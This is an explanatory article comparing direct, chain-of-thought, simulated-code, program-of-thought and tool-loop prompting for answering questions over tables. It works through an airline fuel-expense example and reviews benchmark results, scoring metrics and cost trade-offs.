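# Chain-of-thought, program-of-thought and tool-use prompting for reasoning over tables and other structured data: accuracy, cost and faithfulness

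## What are the ways to prompt a language model to reason over a table?

Table question answering means answering a question in ordinary language from the contents of one or more tables, such as how much an airline's costs rose between two years. A large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, can take the table and the question together as its input, or prompt. The model may then give the answer outright, work towards it in words, write a program for a computer to run, or call tools repeatedly and read the results, depending largely on the instructions in the prompt.

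These methods differ in accuracy and cost. They also show very different amounts of working for a reader to check, and that working may not be what produced the answer.

### Structured data and how a model reads it

Structured data is information kept in a fixed arrangement, where position carries part of the meaning. The number 24, for example, can't be interpreted without knowing that it is in the row for 2018 and the column for fuel's share of expenses. *Large Language Model for Table Processing* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts tables by where people keep them. Spreadsheets tend to have merged cells, headers in several layers and stray notes, which help human readers but are hard for programs to process. Web tables appear on pages whose titles and text help explain them. Database tables are much stricter because their creators declare a schema in advance, which specifies the column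 names, the type of data in each column and the links to other tables. Tables in PDFs and scanned documents must be extracted before anyone can query them.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as an airline and the city where it has a hub, rather than in rows and columns. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 277 papers, lists knowledge graphs among the extra inputs that can accompany a table.

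A table has two dimensions and a prompt has one, so somebody has to flatten it. Serialisation means writing a table out as a string of text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *TableBench*, print a small table of an airline's fuel costs. In Markdown, a light markup that separates cells with vertical bars, four of its six columns look like this:

```
| Year | Fuel Expense | Average Price | Operating Expense Percentage |
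|------|--------------|---------------|------------------------------|
| 2018 | $9,307       | $2.25         | 24%                          |
| 2017 | $6,913       | $1.74         | 20%                          |
| 2016 | $5,813       | $1.49         | 18%                          |
```

CSV puts commas between the cells instead. HTML, the language of web pages, wraps every cell in tags. JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, usually repeats the column name beside each value, so "Fuel Expense" would appear three times here. This repetition has mixed effects. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found JSON slightly ahead of Markdown and LaTeX (a typesetting language) overall. JSON was better for looking up a value and worse for calculations that run in order across many rows.

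Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) point out in *LTEM* that HTML and LaTeX can express merged cells, while Markdown and CSV cannot. But the two richer formats take more tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and that providers bill for. In their tests on 1,089 synthetic tables, the average table took 149 tokens in CSV, 217 in Markdown and 392 in HTML. Accuracy averaged over five models ranged only from 80.8% for CSV to 81.2% for HTML, with LaTeX behind at 77.7%, partly because the scoring program failed to parse more of its answers. The near-tie among the other formats may be partly due to how they built the test. They kept a question only if two small models both reached the reference answer, which would remove many of the hard cases where format might matter. On HiTab, a set of real tables with layered headers, accuracy fell to about 29%, and HTML still beat their own Markdown extension by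 only 0.6 percentage points.

Other comparisons lean mildly towards HTML. Most models scored best with it on the telecommunications tables of *TeleTables* (2026), although Markdown used 42% fewer tokens and stayed competitive. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), 7 of 11 agents did better with HTML, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with a hierarchical form of Markdown. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) found a smaller token saving for Markdown, 8–17%, at similar accuracy on questions about long documents with many tables. Zhou and colleagues find no format that is best across datasets and models, and the newer results support this. A plain table like the airline's can be given as Markdown or CSV with little risk. HTML is the safer first guess for layered headers, but a trial on the model in question is a better guide than any of these averages.

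Some tables are too large to fit in a prompt. In *Large Language Models are few(1)-shot Table Reasoners* (2022), Chen kept prompts short by cutting every table to its first 22 rows and 8 columns, so the model could not see an answer in row 23. For a database, prompts usually leave out most of the contents and give the model the schema, often as the CREATE TABLE statements that define each table in SQL, the standard database language. The model then knows the column names but may not see any values until a query runs.

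### Five forms of prompting, worked on one table

For the airline table, Wu and colleagues pose this question: by how much did overall operating expenses rise in 2018 compared with 2017? The table has no column for operating expenses. It has fuel expense, and it has a column headed "Operating Expense Percentage", which gives fuel's share of the total. Fuel cost $9,307 in 2018 and made up 24% of operating expenses, so the total was 9,307 / 0.24 = 38,779.17. For 2017 the total was 6,913 / 0.20 = 34,565. The rise is 4,214.17. (The unit, missing from the table, is millions of dollars.)

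Five forms of prompting can produce that number. They differ in what does the division and in what the model's context contains when the answer appears.

| Method | Who calculates | What the model has seen before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | The model, with nothing written down | The table and the question |
| Chain of thought (CoT) | The model, in words | Also its own written steps |
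| Simulated code | The model, guessing what its code would output | Also its own code and its guesses |
| Program of thought (PoT) | An interpreter | The table, the question and its own program; the program's output is the answer |
| Tool loop | An interpreter or another tool | Also the real result of each call |

Wu and colleagues write the prompt as a table T, a question Q and a few worked examples E. *RUST-BENCH* (2025) lists such "few-shot" examples as a separate technique, alongside direct prompting, CoT and PoT, but examples can accompany any of the five forms. Self-consistency, which means sampling several solutions and taking the most frequent answer, can also be used with any of them.

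**Direct prompting** asks for the answer alone: (T, Q, E) → A. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), the basic prompt is the data followed by "Based on the given table, answer the following question". If the prompt also says to print only a number, the model should print 4,214.17. It has to do both divisions and the subtraction internally before it writes the first digit. A reader can explain a wrong answer of 2,394, which is the rise in fuel cost, but can't tell whether an answer of 4,150 means the model misread a cell or made a mistake in the division.

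**Chain of thought** has the model write its steps in words before the answer: (T, Q, E) → r₁, r₂, …, rₖ, A, where each r is a step. For the airline, the steps would state that total expenses equal fuel expense divided by fuel's share, then give 38,779.17 for 2018, 34,565 for 2017 and the difference. The model can read each number it has written when it works out the next step, so it doesn't have to do everything at once. But it still does the arithmetic itself, and swapping two digits, such as writing 38,797 for 38,779, would give a wrong answer of about 4,232.

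The model can also copy the wrong data from the table. It might wrongly take $5,813 from the 2016 row and then divide it correctly. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, used a stronger model to check written reasoning for misquoted or skipped table content. On questions about Wikipedia tables, 14% of the responses from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, contained at least one such error. After making an error, a model often repeated it, relying on its own text more than on the table.

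With **simulated code**, the model writes commands and predicts their output without running them. Wu and colleagues call this symbolic chain of thought and represent each round as an analysis of what to do next, a command in Python (a common programming language) and a simulated result. The model repeats these rounds until it reaches an answer. For the airline, it would write `9307 / 0.24` and then, on the next line, its predicted result, 38779.17. Code may help the model lay out the calculation precisely, but the numbers are as fallible as in CoT, and a reader who mistakes them for interpreter output will trust them too much.

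In **program-of-thought** prompting, the model writes a program P, and an interpreter runs it to calculate the answer A: (T, Q, E) → P → A. A short program is enough here.

```python
fuel = {2018: 9307, 2017: 6913}
share = {2018: 0.24, 2017: 0.20}
total = {year: fuel[year] / share[year] for year in fuel}
print(round(total[2018] - total[2017], 2))
```

The interpreter prints 4214.17 and, barring a bug, will do so every time, but errors can occur at any step before the arithmetic. In this version the model copied four values out of the table and could have miscopied one. A program that loads the table from a file avoids that risk, but Python reads "$9,307" as text, so dividing it raises an error and the program returns no answer. In the 2024 TableBench runs, which allowed one attempt, even GPT-4-Turbo's code executed only 78.67% of the time. A worse case is a program that strips the percent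 signs but doesn't divide by 100. It computes 9,307 / 24 − 6,913 / 20 and returns 42.14 without raising an error. Plain PoT doesn't pass that result back to the model, so the model has no chance to catch the mistake.

Text-to-SQL works the same way, with a database in place of the interpreter. The model translates the question into a SQL query, the database runs it, and the result is the answer.

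In **a tool loop**, the model calls a tool, reads the result, and decides whether to make another call or answer. Zhou and colleagues report that such systems often use ReAct prompting, in which the model alternates between written thoughts and actions. On the airline question, a first call might display the table and reveal that the fuel figures contain dollar signs. A second call cleans the columns, computes, and returns 42.14. The model could notice that this is too small, since fuel alone went up by 2,394, and correct the percentages in a third call, which gives 4,214.17. But it may instead accept 42.14, or make several more calls on a problem it had already solved. It also writes the final answer itself, so it can still miscopy a correct result.

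All five forms can fail if the model misreads the question or the column label. A model that takes "Operating Expense Percentage" for a growth rate will get a wrong answer with any of them, and running code won't correct it. All five are also limited by the precision of the data. United Airlines (2019), whose annual figures match the fuel columns, reported operating expenses of $38,011 million for 2018 and $34,113 million for 2017. The true rise was $3,898 million, but that figure would be marked wrong on a test set where the correct answer is 4,214.17. The two differ because the table rounds its percentages. A printed 24% could stand for anything from 23.5% to 24.5%, and a printed 20% for 19.5% to 20.5%, so the table is consistent with a rise of anywhere from about $2,540 million to about $5,880 million. A careful analyst would answer "roughly $4,200 million" and give a wide margin of error.

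### The main test sets and what their scores miss

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a handful of public test sets. WikiTableQuestions, from 2015, has roughly 4,000 test questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia tables, many of them involving comparison, counting or arithmetic. TabFact also uses Wikipedia tables, but the model judges whether a claim is true or false, so guessing scores about 50%. FinQA asks for calculations based on tables in company reports and the surrounding text. TAT-QA also combines tables and text from financial reports. TabMWP contains school mathematics problems, each with a small table. TableBench has 886 questions in 18 categories, from fact checking to forecasting and drawing charts, with an emphasis on numerical tables. BIRD tests how well models translate questions into SQL queries on large databases.

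Zhou and colleagues warn that models may have been trained on the older test sets WikiTableQuestions and TabFact, which would inflate their scores. Errors in the reference answers have the opposite effect. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (2026) corrected some clear mistakes in WikiTableQuestions, and every model it tested scored higher.

Exact match, the usual measure for short answers, counts an answer as right if it equals the reference string. It marks answers wrong for harmless differences in form, such as "Jan 1" against "01-01", or 4,214 against 4,214.17. Researchers therefore normalise answers first, for example by stripping punctuation, but different teams use different rules, and Zhou and colleagues caution that this can make comparisons between systems misleading. Normalising also doesn't remove every harmless difference. With HTML tables, the models that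 Kim and colleagues tested scored 81% on normalised exact match and 94.5% on a check that extracts the numbers and allows a small tolerance.

ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer's wording appears, in the same order, in the reference. It suits answers in sentences but handles numbers badly. Suppose the reference is "4214" and the model writes "Operating expenses rose by 4214". Only one of the five words matches, so the usual combined score is 0.33 for a correct answer. If the reference is that full sentence and the model writes it with 2394 instead of 4214, the score is 0.8 for a wrong answer. *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) reports that ROUGE-L scores dropped because models gave correct answers as full sentences, and *The Power of Order* (2026) found that ROUGE-L did not track human ratings of table answers.

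Wu and colleagues had reasonable grounds for scoring most of TableBench with ROUGE-L. They forced answers into a terse format, and across eight models the ROUGE-L averages correlated at 0.995 with human scores. That is good evidence that ROUGE-L can rank models under the same format rules, but much weaker evidence that any individual score is accurate. Later users of TableBench have changed the scoring. *Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting* (2026) uses exact match for fact checking, a match within 10% for forecasting and statistics, and ROUGE-L for other analysis. United's true figure of 3,898 would fail an exact match but pass the 10% test, so two TableBench scores are comparable only if they use the same scoring rules.

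An increasingly common alternative is to have another model compare the answer with the reference. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) tested scoring methods on 350 answers, half of them deliberately wrong. Two text-similarity metrics, BLEU and BERTScore, scored right and wrong answers so similarly that no cut-off could separate them. A model acting as judge accepted 95.8% of the correct answers and 0.8% of the wrong ones. The questions were simple lookups, though, and judging a long analysis is harder.

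The standard measure for programs and SQL queries is execution accuracy, the share that return the reference result when run. It rightly ignores differences in how people write code, but it also counts a query as correct when it gets the right result by luck. For a question about the fuel expense in the year with the highest fuel price, a query that just picks the latest year returns the right result, $9,307, because prices happened to peak in that year, 2018. The same query would fail if the table also had a row for 2019 with a lower price.

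None of these measures covers the reasoning steps. On WikiTableQuestions, 47% of the Qwen3-8B responses in which Yang and colleagues found a misquoted or missing value still ended in the right answer.

### Why reasoning models blur the line

In 2022 it was easy to control whether a model answered directly or used CoT. Chen showed GPT-3 examples with bare answers to get bare answers, and examples with explanations to get explanations. This doesn't work with a reasoning model, because it is trained to produce a long reasoning trace before answering, whether or not the prompt requests one. Given the direct prompt about the airline, it will probably write out both divisions in its trace, check them, and then print only 4,214.17. By the definition above, that is CoT. The user may see none of it, since some providers hide the trace or show only a summary. The visible reasoning, meaning the text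 a user can read, can therefore be empty even though the model wrote several hundred words.

In recent papers, "direct" may describe only the prompt, and the model may still reason in steps before answering. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* runs GPT-5 Mini, a reasoning model, in a "Direct" mode, mainly to compare it with a mode that uses code. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but the Direct result doesn't show how well a model performs without intermediate steps.

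Some models let the user switch the reasoning trace off, but this does not fully separate direct prompting from CoT, because the model can still reason step by step in its ordinary answer. *ReasonTabQA* (2026), for example, collected worked solutions to table questions from models in both thinking and no-thinking modes, and required a complete logical chain from each. A clean test of direct prompting on such a model needs the thinking mode off and an instruction to print only the answer. Otherwise, the direct-prompting baseline may also contain written steps, and a gain credited to CoT may only come from writing more of them.

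## How much does writing out the steps in words help?

Written steps help most when a question needs several operations on the table and the model would otherwise answer immediately. In those cases, CoT has often added 10 to 20 percentage points on the standard test sets. It adds little to a reasoning model, which already writes steps in its trace, and has lowered scores in some tests.

### Why intermediate text can help

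Chen gave GPT-3 a table of ten motorcycle riders and asked for the total wins of the Belgian ones. To answer, a model has to find the country column, pick out the Belgian riders' rows, read the number of wins in each and add them up. With CoT, GPT-3 first named three Belgian riders and then wrote 3+3+1=7. To work out the sum, it needed only the three numbers it had just written.

The answer was right, but the list left out a fourth Belgian, Gaston Rahier. He has no wins in the table, so the omission did not change the total. If the question had been how many Belgian riders there were, the same list would have given three instead of four.

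Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, examined models' internals to see what the written list does. They scattered up to 20 short records through long passages of text and asked models to count them, first with reasoning mode off and then with it on. In the shortest passages, median accuracy without reasoning was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, averaged over all counts and passage lengths.

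The reason was visible inside two of the models. Models use attention to weight each part of the input by its relevance to the next word. Without written steps, both models spread their attention over all the records when answering, and the internal signal for the count was blurred. With steps, they attended mainly to the next record, wrote it down and updated an internal count, even when the list had no numbers. The records were prose sentences, so this isn't direct evidence about tables, but counting the rows that meet a condition is a very similar task.

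The model is also more likely to make a mistake on a longer list. If each step fails independently with probability γ, the model gets all N items right with probability (1 − γ)^N. For 20 items, that is 82% with a 1% error rate and 36% with a 5% error rate. Longer inputs also seem to raise the error rate per step. With five records in a 1,000-token passage, reasoning raised the accuracy of the small model Gemma-4-E4B from 36.7% to 100%. In a 20,000-token passage, it raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 43.3%. Writing out the steps therefore can't be expected to make up for a model's trouble finding the right rows in a very large table.

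### The 2022 result: GPT-3 with one worked example

Chen ran the first well-known test of CoT on tables. Each prompt contained a table, one or two examples with answers, and a new question. The direct and CoT versions differed only in whether the examples included explanations, so the comparison isolates the effect of the written steps fairly well. The main model was the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.

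On WikiTableQuestions, one worked example with an explanation raised exact match from 24.0% to 44.2%, and a second raised it to 45.7%. On TabFact, the gain from one example was much smaller, from 72.0% to 75.5%. On FEVEROUS, another set of true-or-false claims with messier tables, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.7%, or about 34 more correct answers out of 2,295, which could be due to chance.

Guessing partly explains why writing out the steps helped less on TabFact than on WikiTableQuestions. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the claims and flips a coin for the rest. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1. On TabFact this puts the share GPT-3 knew at 44% without steps and 51% with them, a gain of 7 points instead of 3.5. That is still about a third of the 20-point gain on WikiTableQuestions.

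The rest probably comes from differences between the two tasks. A claim already contains a candidate answer, and one mismatch is enough to reject it. A rough impression of the column is enough to check a claim that the Belgian riders had 15 wins, while an open question requires the exact total. TabFact also includes a subset of simple claims that need no counting or ranking, so there is less to break into steps.

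Truncation lowered the scores for both prompts. Chen kept only 22 rows and 8 columns and cut each cell to its first ten words, which removed some of the evidence. He named large tables as the main source of error.

Model size mattered a great deal. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored about half as well as the largest one on WikiTableQuestions, and on TabFact every model of that size or smaller scored close to chance. Chen concluded that the ability to reason over tables appears only in large models. That was a fair reading of the GPT-3 results, but smaller models can now do it too. In the *ReasonTabQA* tests, Qwen3-8B, which is not much larger than the GPT-3 model that did poorly in 2022, scored 66.0% on WikiTableQuestions with its thinking mode off.

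The mistakes that Chen printed were mostly in reading, and the arithmetic in them was fine:

- Asked how many countries had at least $1 billion in cinema revenue, GPT-3 listed the ten correct entries and then added "world", the total row at the bottom. It answered 11.
- One claim said that an episode had the second-highest number in its series. GPT-3 correctly found that a different episode had the highest number, and rejected the claim for that reason. The claim was true.

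In both cases a reader can find the mistake in seconds, which they couldn't do from just "11" or "false". Chen also read 100 chains that had led to correct answers and judged about 90% of them grounded in the table. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-3 wasn't inventing data to reach the right answer. But a chain can agree with the table without having produced the answer, and the example with the missing Belgian shows how easily an incomplete chain can look correct.

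### The same comparison with newer models

*TabTracer* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested direct prompting and CoT as baselines for its system, which searches over sequences of tool calls. The tests used TabFact, WikiTableQuestions and CRT, a harder set of 728 open-ended questions. Each cell below gives percent accuracy with direct prompting, then with CoT.

| Model | TabFact | WikiTableQuestions | CRT |
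|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 86.0 → 94.4 | 66.3 → 75.8 | 55.1 → 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 → 91.8 | 62.7 → 76.7 | 52.8 → 61.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 79.2 → 91.9 | 56.2 → 54.1 | 49.0 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 94.1 → 93.0 | 75.9 → 75.5 | 60.9 → 62.0 |

The first two models have no built-in reasoning mode, and both gained on all three sets. Even without written steps, they were already far ahead of GPT-3, so CoT had fewer errors left to fix. GPT-4.1-mini gained 8.4 points on TabFact and 9.5 on WikiTableQuestions, a much smaller difference between the two sets than Chen found.

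Writing out the steps helped GPT-4.1-mini almost exclusively on numerical questions. On 2,229 arithmetic-heavy questions from WikiTableQuestions, which Luo and colleagues scored separately, CoT raised its score from 59.98% to 79.84%. Subtracting these results from those for the full set of 4,344 questions gives an estimate for the rest of about 73% without steps and 72% with them. The pattern was similar on CRT, where GPT-4.1-mini rose from 29.2% to 44.1% on the 204 numerical questions and fell by about a point on the others. Qwen2.5-72B, by contrast, also gained about 8 points on the non-numerical part of WikiTableQuestions. Even with steps, both models got more than half of the numerical CRT questions wrong.

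In the last row of the table, Qwen3-32B had its thinking mode on, so it was writing out steps under both prompts. The CoT prompt raised its score only from 78.56% to 80.54% on the arithmetic-heavy questions and made no real difference on the full set, but this doesn't show that writing out steps fails to help a strong model. Under the direct prompt, the last two rows show that turning thinking on added 14.9 points on TabFact, 19.7 on WikiTableQuestions and 11.9 on CRT.

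(Luo and colleagues call the model with thinking off "Qwen3-32B-Direct". The label describes the model's setting, not the prompt, and is easy to misread.)

In the row with thinking off, CoT raised this model's accuracy by 12.7 points on TabFact and 10.9 on the arithmetic-heavy questions, yet its total on WikiTableQuestions fell. The same subtraction implies a drop from about 62% to 47% on the remaining questions, whose answers are mostly names and other text. Scoring is a likelier cause than worse reasoning, because it's hard to see why writing out steps would help with yes-or-no answers and numbers but hurt the reasoning behind names. After several sentences of reasoning, a model may give its answer in a longer form that exact match rejects, and this is more likely with a name than with a "yes" or a number. If so, part of the apparent harm comes from how the model phrased its answers, not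 how well it read the table.

Self-consistency with five CoT samples per question raised the WikiTableQuestions scores by a further 1.5 to 2.4 points for three of the four configurations, and by 5.1 points for Qwen3-32B with thinking off.

### Where steps added nothing or lowered the score

Results for older models are mixed. *Chain-of-Table* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested three such models with direct prompting, with examples that gave answers without reasoning, and with chain-of-thought prompting.

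| Model and test set | Direct | Examples with bare answers | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, WikiTableQuestions | 60.59 | 60.33 | 60.43 |
| GPT-3.5, WikiTableQuestions | 51.84 | 52.56 | 53.48 |
| LLaMA 2, WikiTableQuestions | 23.90 | 35.52 | 36.05 |
| PaLM 2, TabFact | 77.92 | 78.06 | 79.05 |
| GPT-3.5, TabFact | 70.45 | 71.54 | 65.37 |
| LLaMA 2, TabFact | 44.86 | 62.01 | 60.52 |

Wang and colleagues describe the PaLM 2 result on WikiTableQuestions as a decrease and attribute it to the complexity of the tables. The difference is 0.16 points, or about seven questions, so it's better described as no effect. Table complexity may still explain why writing out the steps didn't help. In one table they show, a cyclist's name and nationality share a cell. A model that can't separate the two will misread the cell and answer wrongly, whether or not it writes out the steps.

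CoT can easily get too much credit. LLaMA 2 scored 12 points higher on WikiTableQuestions with CoT than with the direct prompt, but examples with bare answers alone raised its score by 11.6 points. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from examples showing what an answer should look like. A fair test of CoT needs a baseline with the same number of examples, as Chen's had. Examples can also lower accuracy. In tests by Luo and colleagues, adding three to five examples without reasoning steps lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on WikiTableQuestions from 66.3% to 56.5%.

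Among these older results, CoT clearly hurt only GPT-3.5 on TabFact, where it scored 5 points lower, too large a drop to be chance on about 2,000 claims. Such claims often need only one lookup, and when a model already gets that lookup right, writing out the steps can help little and may lead to a wrong answer. Misquoted cells, which Yang and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B's reasoning, could also cause wrong answers. Neither explanation has been tested on the GPT-3.5 result, though, and GPT-3.5 gained slightly from writing out steps on the other set.

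In TableBench, Wu and colleagues found that small models did better with direct prompting than with prompts that asked for reasoning, while larger models clearly benefited from writing out steps. They attribute much of the difference to how well the models followed instructions. The scoring program had to extract a final answer in a fixed format, and it is much easier to give only that answer than to write several stages of analysis and then format the answer correctly. A small model could work out the right figure and still score nothing because it put the figure in the wrong place. However, scores from direct prompting levelled off even when nearly all of a model's answers were in the right format, while the reasoning methods had more room to improve.

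For a small model, it's worth checking how many answers the program failed to extract before attributing errors to the reasoning. A second, very short call that asks only for the final answer would separate extraction failures from reasoning errors.

### Asking a reasoning model to think step by step

The flat row for Qwen3-32B fits a broader finding. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, asking each question 25 times with each of three prompts. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, another told it to think step by step, and the third gave neither instruction.

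The step-by-step prompt beat the direct one on the five models without built-in reasoning, by between 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). The three reasoning models showed only small changes: o3-mini gained 2.9 points, o4-mini gained 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. Their responses took 20–80% longer.

Over 25 repeats of each question, writing out the steps raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's average but cut the share of questions it got right all 25 times by 17.2 points. A question that a model always answers correctly without steps can drop out of that share if one of the 25 written solutions goes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points on the same measure. A single run would not show these changes in consistency, which matter alongside the average for anyone who needs the same table query to give the same answer every day.

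The direct prompt also made the baseline unusually low. With no instruction, many of the models wrote out some reasoning anyway, and Meincke and colleagues point out that demanding a bare answer can hurt a model's performance by preventing this. In everyday use, people usually choose between a CoT prompt and no instruction, and the gain from CoT is smaller there than when the alternative is a forced bare answer.

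None of the 198 questions involved a table, and all were multiple choice, so the study can't show how much CoT helps with finding cells or adding up a column. Its result for reasoning models probably carries over to tables, because these models reason without being prompted to, whatever the task, and because Qwen3-32B behaved the same way on tables.

### Turning the reasoning itself on and off

For current models, the wording of the prompt matters less than whether the reasoning mode is on. Several tests from 2026 compare results on tables with the mode on and off. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026) uses questions about financial spreadsheets, and *ReasonTabQA* adds industrial tables to the public ones.

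| Source | Model | Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FinSheet-Bench* | GPT-5.2 | Financial spreadsheets | 57.7% | 80.4% |
| *FinSheet-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Financial spreadsheets | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | WikiTableQuestions | 56.2% | 75.9% |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | CRT | 49.0% | 60.9% |
| *ReasonTabQA* | Qwen3-8B | WikiTableQuestions | 66.0% | 76.9% |
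| *ReasonTabQA* | Qwen3-8B | HiTab (layered headers) | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| *ReasonTabQA* | Qwen3-32B | Industrial tables | 53.1% | 58.8% |

On spreadsheets, GPT-5.2 with reasoning off scored only 3.6 points higher than GPT-4o, a model released more than a year earlier. Nearly all of its lead with reasoning on came from the reasoning.

The *ReasonTabQA* rows are harder to interpret because the models appear to have answered by writing code that an interpreter then ran. The reasoning may therefore have helped by producing better programs. This would also explain why Qwen3-8B with reasoning off beat the much larger Qwen3-32B on WikiTableQuestions. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B rose from 39.4% to 54.6% on the Chinese questions about industrial tables but stayed at 43.2% on the English ones.

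Very small models may not benefit at all. *WildTableBench* (2026) tested pairs of Qwen3-VL models on images of tables, with one model in each pair trained to reason and the other to answer without a long trace. At 2 billion parameters the reasoning version did slightly worse, 4.1% against 5.8%, and at 4 billion the two were level. The reasoning version led by 14.7% to 9.9% at 8 billion and by 34.7% to 25.2% at 235 billion. A model that can't make out the cells in an image can't reason reliably about them. Size isn't the only factor, though, because a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model in *TeleTables* beat most of the larger models without reasoning. *TeleTables* presented its tables as text, and the reasoning models' lead was clearest on questions with several steps.

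Accuracy gains shrink as models do more reasoning. *ReasonLab* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions without tables, found that turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added between 0.5 and 2.1 points across four model families. At a medium setting, the models used only 7–20% of their allowed tokens, so a higher limit often changed nothing. A table question that requires going through 200 rows could well need more tokens than a multiple-choice question.

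## When does handing the calculation to a program help?

PoT helps most when a question needs many calculations, large numbers or an equation to solve, and when the model reliably writes code that runs. In 2022 it beat CoT by as much as 24 percentage points on questions about company reports. Newer models make fewer arithmetic mistakes when they reason in words, and the strongest gain from code mainly on hard calculations. CoT often does better on questions about names, claims and what a table means.

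### From question to program to answer

The method comes from *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022). The prompt contains an instruction, the table as text, any accompanying paragraphs and the question. It usually also includes four to eight worked examples, each pairing a question with a short Python program. The model writes a similar program for the new question, an interpreter runs it, and the final value of the variable `ans` is the answer.

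Suppose a table gives revenue of 206,588 for 2018 and 181,001 for 2017, and the question is how fast revenue grew. The program might be:

```python
revenue_2018 = 206588
revenue_2017 = 181001
increase = revenue_2018 - revenue_2017
ans = increase / revenue_2017 * 100
```

The interpreter returns 14.14 (rounded). The single line `(206588 - 181001) / 181001 * 100` would give the same result, but the longer version breaks the work into steps and names each number after what it stands for. Chen and colleagues consider these two features the difference between PoT and simply writing an equation.

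PoT also works without examples, though the model may then put its reasoning in comments, which the interpreter ignores. Chen and colleagues discouraged this by making the model less likely to produce the `#` that starts a comment. They also stopped programs from importing extra modules, because model-written code could do damage such as deleting a folder.

Sometimes the program's output needs one more step before it answers the question. If the program calculates that two trains will meet 2.05 hours after 11 am, that result still has to be converted to 1:03 pm. Chen and colleagues passed the output back to the model for this kind of conversion on one multiple-choice test set, the only one of their test sets that needed it.

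Another team published program-aided language models (PAL) at about the same time. PAL is nearly the same technique as PoT, though its programs mix code with reasoning in words. When Chen and colleagues compared the two on six sets of school mathematics problems, PoT led by about 6 points on two sets, and the methods were within a point of each other on the other four.

### The argument from compounding error

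Chen and colleagues gave three reasons to hand the calculation to a program. Models make arithmetic mistakes, especially with large numbers. They also struggle with complicated equations. For example, finding the interest rate at which three years of compound interest on $20,000 exceeds simple interest by $1,000 means solving a cubic equation. A Python library can solve it immediately (the rate is about 12.6%). Finally, a model working in words has to write out every round of a repeated calculation, while a program needs only a short loop.

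They illustrate the last point with a rough calculation. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, its chance of getting fifty right in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Like the estimate for long lists, this assumes that steps fail independently and at the same rate. It also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. The result depends heavily on the 90% accuracy per addition. At 99%, the chance of getting all fifty right is 61%. Many table questions need far fewer than fifty operations. The airline question needed two divisions and a subtraction, which a model would get right 73% of the time at 90% per operation and 97% of the time at 99%.

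The argument also leaves out the ways a program can fail. Let r be the chance that the model reads the table correctly and plans the right calculation, p its chance of doing one operation correctly in words, n the number of operations, and e the chance that its program runs. If r is the same for both methods, CoT succeeds with probability r × pⁿ and PoT with probability r × e, so PoT is better only when e is greater than pⁿ. Code helps more when the calculation is long or the model is bad at arithmetic, but frequent crashes can cancel the advantage.

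### Large gains in 2022, and where they came from

Most of the 2022 tests used Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on code. These are its scores on the four test sets with tables (ConvFinQA turns financial questions like FinQA's into conversations):

| Test set | Direct | CoT | PoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 25.6 | 40.4 | 64.5 |
| ConvFinQA | 40.0 | 45.6 | 64.6 |
| TAT-QA | 55.0 | 61.4 | 69.0 |
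| TabMWP | 59.4 | 65.2 | 73.2 |

GPT-4 later scored 58.2% on FinQA with CoT and 74.0% with PoT. Rounding can't explain much of the gap, because Chen and colleagues accepted CoT answers on FinQA that were within 0.1% of the reference answer.

PoT gained 24.1 points on FinQA but only 7.6 on TAT-QA. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger gain mainly to big numbers, often in the millions, which Codex miscalculated when it reasoned in words. Some TAT-QA questions have text answers, which an interpreter does little to help produce. Codex also answered more than half of the TAT-QA questions correctly without writing any steps, so it probably had fewer calculations to get wrong.

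The errors that remained on TAT-QA were not arithmetic. Of 198 numerical questions that PoT got wrong, 47% of the programs used a wrong value from the table or text, 33% used the wrong formula, and 15% did both. (Chen and colleagues judged the other 5% to be correct after all.)

On word problems, giving CoT a calculator improved accuracy much less than using PoT, which suggests that bad arithmetic isn't CoT's only weakness. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the equations in Codex's written steps, its score rose only from 65.2% to 65.8% on TabMWP and from 63.1% to 65.4% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems without tables. PoT reached 73.2% on TabMWP and 71.6% on GSM8K. They blame the rigid way the calculator was attached, since it could correct only the equations it could detect in the text. They reported no calculator results for FinQA, where arithmetic seems to have been a much bigger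 problem.

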